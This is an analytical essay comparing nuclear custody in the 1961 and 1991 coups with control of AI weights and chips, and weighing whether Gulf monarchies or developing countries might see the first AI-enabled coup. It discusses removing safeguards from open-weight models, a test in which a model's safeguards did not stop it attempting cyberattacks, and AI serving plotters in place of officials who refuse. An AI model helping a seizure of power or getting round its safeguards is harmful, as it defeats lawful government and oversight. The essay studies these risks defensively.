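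In August 1991, Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. The officers who looked after his nuclear briefcase were in a guesthouse about 100 metres from his own. In testimony to prosecutors, translated by Tsypkin, they said that at 4:32 p.m. on 18 August they lost their normal communications, including the line to the president. A general involved in the plot told their commander that the lines would stay off for 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew about it. The KGB controlled the gates, and the next morning its guards turned away the briefcase officers' replacements.

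In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who was responsible for the system, asked someone to look into the loss and went home as usual, according to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide had damaged the cable, but he had already heard about the coup on the radio and drew his own conclusions. That evening the briefcase officers flew to Moscow in the president's plane, with the terminal's memory erased. Gorbachev regained control about three days after losing it, when he returned to Moscow.

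It is much harder to establish what the plotters gained, because Nikolai Sokov's chapter on the Soviet Union in Sokolski and Tertrais conflicts with Tsypkin's account, and the participants' claims conflict too.

| Whose account | What happened once Gorbachev's briefcase was cut off |
|---|---|
| Boldyrev, in testimony that Tsypkin translates | The whole command system stopped working |
| Tsypkin | Operators in Moscow deactivated the other two briefcases |
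| Sokov | The other two became fully functional |
| Moiseyev, quoted by The Moscow Times | He changed the codes, which made all three useless |
| The prosecutor Valentin Stepankov, in The Moscow Times | The generals could launch without any briefcase |

Boldyrev and Moiseyev had good reason after the coup to play down the danger. The Soviet Union also seems unlikely to have built a deterrent that an enemy could disable by killing one man. A senior Soviet defence official told the prosecutors that the general staff could retaliate against a nuclear attack without the president. The plotters may therefore have been able to order retaliation but not a first strike. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991), Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet expert who testified to the US Senate a month after the coup, said that a first strike needed the approval of all three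 men and of the commanders who operated the weapons. But The World (2016) reports that any one briefcase was enough.

### What the commanders reportedly did

Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, told the same Senate hearing that the heads of the navy, air force and strategic rocket forces had agreed to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He found it "unsettling" that so much depended on individual commanders. Tsypkin also reports the agreement, drawing partly on the memoirs of the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov. Yet days after the coup, Shaposhnikov told a newspaper that conversations with senior colleagues had convinced him he would have difficulty finding allies. Once the coup had failed, officers also had reason to say they had resisted it.

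Even a firm agreement might not have kept the plotters away from the weapons. Sokov argues that on 19 August they raised the alert level of the nuclear forces for several hours by sending orders that bypassed the commanders. At one air base, he writes, the specialists in charge of nuclear weapons loaded them onto aircraft, although Shaposhnikov opposed the coup. The account of the loading comes from one navigator, who could not remember it happening before. His story appeared on a blog twenty years later, so it should be treated with caution.

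Pavlov worried more about the Soviet Union's smaller, tactical nuclear weapons. It had about 15,000 of them, designed for battlefields, and they were easier to move than long-range missiles and had fewer locks. After Gorbachev's return, the US senator Sam Nunn questioned him in Moscow on 2 September about nuclear control and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

The coup failed on the streets of Moscow. 17 Moments in Soviet History's *The August Coup* reports that soldiers and KGB units refused to fire on demonstrators or disperse them. The Moscow Times (2011) adds that generals distrusted plotters who would not put their orders in writing. But *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995) says that the army did not mutiny and that Defense Minister Yazov halted the troops himself after hearing how large the crowds around the Russian parliament were. Both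 accounts may be partly true, since a minister who doubts that his troops will obey has good reason to call them off.

### Custody, codes and divided command

Gorbachev had the legal authority to order a strike, but the KGB controlled the cables that carried his orders. According to Sokov, plotters needed only three people to take that authority from him: the head of the KGB, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Soviet and Russian leaders soon moved the president's bodyguards and communications out of the KGB. A government that runs its AI through one platform has a similar weakness, because whoever administers the platform could lock out the lawful president.

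*Whose Nuclear Button?* distinguishes controls that authorise the use of weapons from controls that enable it. The briefcase sent permission to fire, but the generals held the separate codes that made the missiles work. For AI, a contract or an official's login is a form of permission, but anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

Locks mostly delay someone who already has the weapon. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russian rocket experts estimated that Ukraine could take operational control of the missiles on its territory in nine months. An AI model's safety training may offer even less protection against someone who has its weights, since users can already remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

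Dividing command helped in some ways and hurt in others. In 1961 it exposed Thiry to contradictory orders, but it also prevented the rebel commander of the Sahara from simply ordering him to hand over the device. In 1991 the plotters needed cooperation from commanders who doubted them, unless they could bypass those commanders, as Sokov believes they did. An army that wants two people to approve an AI system's orders therefore has to make sure nobody can reach the system by another route.

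Pauly and Sagan suggest judging a near miss by whether good design or good luck prevented the disaster. In both coups, much depended on officers who hesitated or decided for themselves. Automation would remove many of the people who could do that.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Control of nuclear weapons did little for the plotters in either coup. The French generals seem to have thought of the nuclear device only after they had begun, and the Soviet plotters could not use missiles to clear the crowd around the parliament. Nobody can collect taxes or run a police force with a bomb, and a threat to destroy one's own capital is hard to believe. This gives no reassurance about AI, because plotters who controlled capable AI could use it to do the work of officials and soldiers who refused to cooperate, and both groups lacked such a substitute.

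Custody of AI models differs from custody of nuclear weapons because models can be copied. When France exploded its device, the rebels lost any chance of getting it, but a government that deleted a model from one threatened data centre would leave every other copy intact. Theft of a model is also harder to notice than theft of a warhead, because a thief can copy the model and leave the original in place. Copying also helps lawful governments, since rebels who captured one data centre could not deprive everyone else of the model. Chips are more like nuclear weapons because nobody can copy them, and large data centres are hard to hide and need a lot of electricity.

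A supplier can also cut off AI from a distance, as Anthropic did in June 2026. That would be a powerful defence against plotters who depended on a company's servers, but it would not stop a model running on computers they controlled, such as the military's copies of Claude. Plotters could also use such a switch themselves, as they did against the lawful president at Foros.

Rules that require several people to approve a nuclear strike cause little inconvenience in ordinary times, because leaders almost never consider ordering one. But officials may use AI millions of times a day, and they could not get three signatures for each request. Joint approval is practical for rarer decisions, such as replacing a model, changing whose orders it follows or sending armed machines into a city.

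One advantage of AI over nuclear weapons is that designers could have most government systems stop taking new orders whenever it was unclear who was lawfully in charge, though this would cause some disruption. The political scientist Peter Feaver describes a dilemma in which nuclear weapons must always fire on a lawful order and never fire without one. Designers tend to favour "always" because an enemy strike could arrive within minutes, which is why the Soviet system had ways to work without the president. Air defences may need the same readiness, but a tax office or a police database does not.

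### How little two cases can prove

If plotters in a nuclear state always had a 50% chance of gaining the use of a weapon, two coups would still pass without it happening a quarter of the time. By the 5% test used earlier for rich democracies, two coups in which plotters failed to gain that use cannot rule out any chance below about 78%. These coups are also well known partly because they were alarming, so they are not a fair sample of how states manage dangerous technology.

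Sokolski warns in the book's preface that it is hard to draw useful recommendations from these crises because the circumstances of each were so particular. The private intentions of men like Thiry and Shaposhnikov, who had reputations to protect, matter most, but the evidence about them is the weakest.

The two cases also cannot show that countries with advanced technology face more coups. The French generals rebelled to keep Algeria, and the Soviet plotters wanted to stop a treaty that would have loosened the union. Both groups would have had those motives even if their countries had never built nuclear weapons.

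## Could a Gulf monarchy or another importer of frontier AI come first?

The plotters of 1961 and 1991 could hope to control weapons that their own states had built. A prince who seized power in Abu Dhabi in a few years' time would have some of the world's largest data centres on his territory, but an American company would own the best models running in them, and American officials would decide whether he could buy more chips.

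Some people expect the first AI-enabled coups to happen in countries that import frontier AI. The Gulf monarchies are one candidate, because they are ruled by families and invest heavily in computing. Poorer countries are another, because they buy foreign AI and have weak institutions for restraining whoever uses it.

### What the Gulf states are building

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt (GW) AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build the campus and operate it with American firms. The computing power was reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

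The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* said the first 200 megawatts (MW) should start operating in 2026, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site as under construction on 18 November. Epoch expects the full gigawatt in early 2028. The site would then have the computing power of about two million H100s, roughly what Epoch's figures imply for all of China at the end of 2025.

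According to Epoch, G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother, is the national security adviser and also controls G42, which hosts the country's most powerful computers.

The war with Iran has changed the plans. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the first phase should continue with extra protection, but that the rest of the campus will probably become a network of sites around the country. Officials are considering putting the most sensitive facilities, such as those for military data, inside mountains. G42 says work is going as planned.

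Saudi Arabia is further behind. Its sovereign wealth fund set up a national AI company, Humain, in May 2025. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain wants 1.9 GW of AI capacity by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034. The kingdom's data centres had a combined capacity of 467 MW in early 2026. Some of Humain's chips, made by the American company AMD, are already serving customers, according to *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (TradeArabia, 2026).

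A loan agreement signed in November gives a better idea of the pace. A state fund will lend Humain up to $667 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Most of the money will pay for grid connections that could eventually supply 1 GW, and the rest will buy chips that need only about 25 MW.

| Project | Planned power | Status in late 2026 | Intended users |
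|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW | Under construction, first 200 MW due in 2026 | OpenAI |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4,000 MW | Officials are revising the plan | American cloud companies and approved providers |
| Humain's campus at Neom | 360 MW | Under construction, opening in phases from late 2027 | Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, for up to 50 MW |
| Humain's expansion with Nvidia | 84 MW | First chips due from late 2026 | An unnamed American customer for 50 MW, Humain's own cloud for at least 20 MW |

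The Neom figures come from Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026), and those for the Nvidia expansion from EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). Nebius's agreement is only preliminary. In both cases, foreign customers would take much of the power that has a stated use, so these sites would add much less to the Saudi government's own computing than their size suggests.

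### Who may buy the chips

Washington controls the supply of chips, and it treats the two monarchies differently. In July 2026 it eased its rules for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, expressly including the defence ministry and the armed forces, import advanced AI chips without a licence. Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, can also import them into the UAE without a licence.

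G42's approval lasts only until 6 April 2027. To keep it after that, G42 must either become an American company or persuade the Commerce Department to renew it. Hancock reports that G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American firms. Saudi Arabia does not have the UAE's status, and an analyst she quotes thinks Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement.

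The exemption for the armed forces matters more for coup risk than the size of Stargate UAE does. OpenAI and its American partners would notice if someone took over their cluster, but no foreign company needs to be present in a data centre that the Emirati army owns and runs.

Such a data centre would not have to be large. By Epoch's figures for Stargate UAE, 25 MW would power about 50,000 H100-equivalents. If each ran ten copies of a model, as in the earlier illustration, the data centre would run half a million AI workers.

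### What a ruler could seize and a supplier could switch off

A country that hosts a data centre doesn't necessarily have the models that run there. OpenAI could serve customers from Abu Dhabi without giving G42 a usable copy of its weights. The weights have to be on the chips while a model is running, but a developer can store them encrypted and keep the key abroad. If soldiers entered the building, the company could withhold the key, leaving them with the chips but without a usable model.

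This protection could fail, because someone with physical control of the machines has time to look for a weakness and staff on the site might help. By contrast, a ministry that uses ChatGPT under a contract only has permission to send requests, without having the chips or the weights.

| What the ruler wants | Could he take it by force? | Could a foreign supplier cut it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and buildings | Yes | Not the ones he has, but it could refuse repairs and replacements |
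| Weights of a closed model | Only if he finds a copy he can read | Yes, until he has such a copy |
| Access to a model running abroad | No | Yes, immediately |
| Weights of an open-weight model | He has no need to | No |

Cutting off new chips would hurt a usurper slowly. If 5% of his chips broke each year and he could replace none, 77% would still work after five years. They would be old by then, but he would have had plenty of time to secure his position. Withdrawing a model works much faster, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

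Sensible governments want protection against that kind of interruption. Woodward and Rogoyski advise small and middle powers to run models on computers they control and to keep open-weight models as a fallback. In July, when G42 joined an alliance that promotes open AI, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). These are good ways to keep hospitals and ministries working if an ally withdraws access. But they would equally protect anyone who overthrew the lawful government, because the supplier could not cut off the usurper either.

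Moving data centres into mountains would have a similar effect. It would protect them from Iranian missiles but also make them harder for a friendly state to disable after a coup.

### How power changes hands in Gulf palaces

Gulf rulers face few formal checks on their power, but relatives have sometimes deposed them. In July 1970 Qaboos bin Said overthrew his father, the Sultan of Oman. A small party entered the palace at Salalah, and the wounded sultan signed an abdication. Britain supported the coup and British officers held senior commands in the sultan's forces, so Qaboos had little reason to fear a counterattack.

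Qatar's takeovers needed even less force. In 1972 Khalifa bin Hamad deposed his cousin, who was hunting in Iran. In 1995 Khalifa's son Hamad, the crown prince and defence minister, deposed him while he was in Switzerland.

In Saudi Arabia, the royal family has usually had to agree to a change of ruler. Senior princes and religious scholars transferred the throne from King Saud to his half-brother Faisal in 1964, after a long struggle in which both men could call on armed supporters. In June 2017, King Salman made his son Mohammed bin Salman crown prince in place of Mohammed bin Nayef, who ran the interior ministry. According to press accounts, officials took bin Nayef's phones and pressed him through the night to resign. The government denied this. The king had the authority to replace him and stayed on the throne, so this was not a coup by Powell and Thyne's definition. That November, the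 new crown prince had hundreds of princes, ministers and businessmen detained, and the king dismissed the prince who commanded the National Guard.

None of these men needed many willing supporters. They were already near the top, they isolated one person, and the rest of the family or a foreign protector accepted the result. This makes a takeover easier than in the United States, but it also reduces the role AI could play. If a prince and thirty guards can seize a palace, giving them a chatbot doesn't make their plot an AI-enabled coup, because the AI hasn't replaced many people.

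AI would change more after the takeover. A ruler needs people to run the ministries, the police and the army, and Gulf families have often divided those posts among their branches. The posts give relatives leverage. An uncle who commands a guard force, for example, can use that position to oppose a decision, but he loses it if he is dismissed. A ruler with loyal AI could take those posts away with less worry about who would do the work. AI surveillance could also help him detect when relatives began to plot, which would make a traditional palace coup harder.

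It would be hard to say when that became a self-coup, because an absolute monarch who stops consulting his relatives may break only a custom, whereas an American president who ignores Congress breaks the law. Outsiders might see only that a few officials had retired and the government had signed a new software contract.

Ordinary people already have less power to obstruct a ruler in the UAE than in most countries. Citizens are a small minority, and most workers are foreigners who may have to leave if they lose their jobs. AI would therefore remove less protection there than in South Korea.

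Automation could still come early. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times. Oracle is a partner in the project, so this is partly a sales pitch. But a ruler who wanted the government's AI to be loyal only to him would need one system for the whole government.

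### The case for developing countries

The argument about developing countries starts from their dependence on imported AI. A government that runs its economy and armed forces on American or Chinese models may be unable to change what those models do or to stop using them. The companies that build these models write safeguards with their own country's laws and voters in mind, so a model that would refuse to help with a coup in Washington might help with one abroad.

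A company or a foreign government could also have a motive to help a small local group take power, since the group might offer minerals, a military base or a friendly vote at the United Nations in return. Methods that worked in a country with weak courts could later spread, eventually to the countries that built the AI.

The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic gives this argument some support, because its ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans.

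But if a developer trains a model to refuse to help overthrow governments, that training, unlike a contract, applies to every customer who uses that version. The greater difficulty abroad is judging the facts. A model may be less reliable at identifying which Ugandan or Zambian official has the authority to give an order, and a company's staff may notice misuse in Kampala later than in Chicago. A government in any country could also negotiate a special version with fewer refusals.

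### Huawei and United Fruit

People who make this argument cite two precedents, and both look different on closer inspection.

In August 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that employees of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Ugandan intelligence officers had failed to get into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer turned opposition politician, until Huawei technicians helped them use spyware. The police then stopped his planned rallies and arrested him and dozens of supporters. In Zambia, Huawei employees helped officials spy on opposition bloggers.

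Huawei denied the report. The newspaper found no evidence that executives in China had known of or approved the work, or that anything special about Huawei's equipment had made it possible. Neither case was a coup, since both governments were already in office. Zambia's president lost the next election, in 2021, and left power.

The episode is still relevant because foreigners supplied a skill the Ugandan officers lacked. AI that can break into phones could supply the same skill to many governments at once. It would also remove a safeguard, since a human technician can refuse to help or talk to a reporter.

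United Fruit, an American company, was the largest landowner in Guatemala. In 1952 President Jacobo Árbenz began a land reform that took some of its unused land and offered compensation based on the low value the company had declared for tax. The company lobbied hard in Washington. In June 1954 Carlos Castillo Armas led a few hundred exiles, armed and paid by the CIA, across the border. A CIA radio station made the invasion sound much larger than it was. Guatemalan officers would not fight because they feared that American troops would follow, so Árbenz resigned.

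In Guatemala in 1954, a foreign sponsor did help a small group take over a country, but that sponsor was the US government. Historians disagree about whether United Fruit's land or fear of communism mattered more to its decision. United Fruit's conduct was not clearly legal in the US, where the Justice Department sued the company under antitrust law within days of President Árbenz's fall.

Guatemala's army was much larger than the exile force that invaded. The exiles succeeded because the army's officers were misled about the force they faced, or correctly judged what Washington might do next. AI could produce the false broadcasts far more cheaply today, but the threat of American troops would still have to come from the United States.

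### Later access against weaker institutions

There are good reasons to expect importers to face this risk later. Their leaders get new models later, and suppliers can cut them off. Many of their offices still rely on paper, so controlling the software wouldn't give a plotter control of the work.

Getting chips is another obstacle. Since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless an American company will receive them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says there is an unusually high risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted. The same rule restricts exports to foreign data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, so Washington now has some control over who a host country's data centres serve as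 well as which chips the country can buy.

Open-weight models weaken the argument that importers depend on their suppliers. These models trail the best closed ones by months, but nobody can withdraw them. In the British and American test of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that breaking into a weakly defended company network from start to finish no longer requires a closed model. The networks of an opposition party or a provincial newspaper may be no better defended.

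Whether the delay protects an importing country depends on how much weaker an AI would suffice for a coup there. In a hypothetical example, a coup requires AI at capability level 100 in a frontier country but only level 90 in a country with weak institutions. The best models in this example are now at level 90 and gain two points a month.

| Plotters in the importing country get new AI | Coup feasible there | Coup feasible in the frontier country |
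|---|---|---|
| Eight months late | Month 8 | Month 5 |
| Four months late | Month 4 | Month 5 |
| At once, from a foreign sponsor | Month 0 | Month 5 |

The frontier country comes first only if the delay is longer than the time its developers take to get from the lower level to the higher one. If models gained twenty points a month, the frontier country would reach level 100 in half a month, and even a four-month delay would keep the importer behind. The claim about frontier countries is therefore stronger if AI speeds up its own development. If progress is gradual, weak institutions could easily matter more than early access.

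This example assumes that the importer has enough computers and has automated the offices that matter. If either step took an extra year, the frontier country would come first in every row. A sponsor could supply computing power from abroad, but it could not quickly give another country's police force digital records or robots.

A sponsor would, however, remove two of the importer's disadvantages. Its allies would not have to wait for a public release, and the supplier would not want to cut them off. But the new rulers would lose their independence, since whoever could switch off their AI could threaten to do so whenever they disobeyed.

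### Feasible, attempted or successful?

A Gulf monarchy could plausibly be the first importing country where an AI-enabled coup becomes feasible. It could have the chips, a centralised government and a ruler with few legal limits. A coup might even become feasible there before it does in the United States, if American institutions proved much harder to overcome and open-weight models stayed only a few months behind the frontier. But the Gulf's largest data centres are still unfinished, and there is no sign that it is ahead of the United States now.

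The Gulf is a weaker candidate for the first visible attempt or the first recognised success. Princes have taken power without AI, and a monarch who used AI to sideline his family might never do anything outsiders would call a coup.

Developing countries are more likely to see the first attempt at an AI-enabled coup. There are many of them, some already have frequent coups, and a plotter can try an open-weight model whether or not it is good enough. They could also see the first success, because countries outside the frontier are more likely to come first whenever the yearly risk in frontier countries is low, as the earlier head-start calculation shows. But dependence on foreign AI does not by itself make a coup feasible there sooner.

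The best reason to think an AI-enabled coup might be feasible first in an importing country is that it could have a foreign sponsor. If a few people in Washington or Beijing had exclusive access to a model, they might find a small state much easier to take over than their own. The coup would happen in the importing country, but the people able to start or stop it would be in a frontier one.
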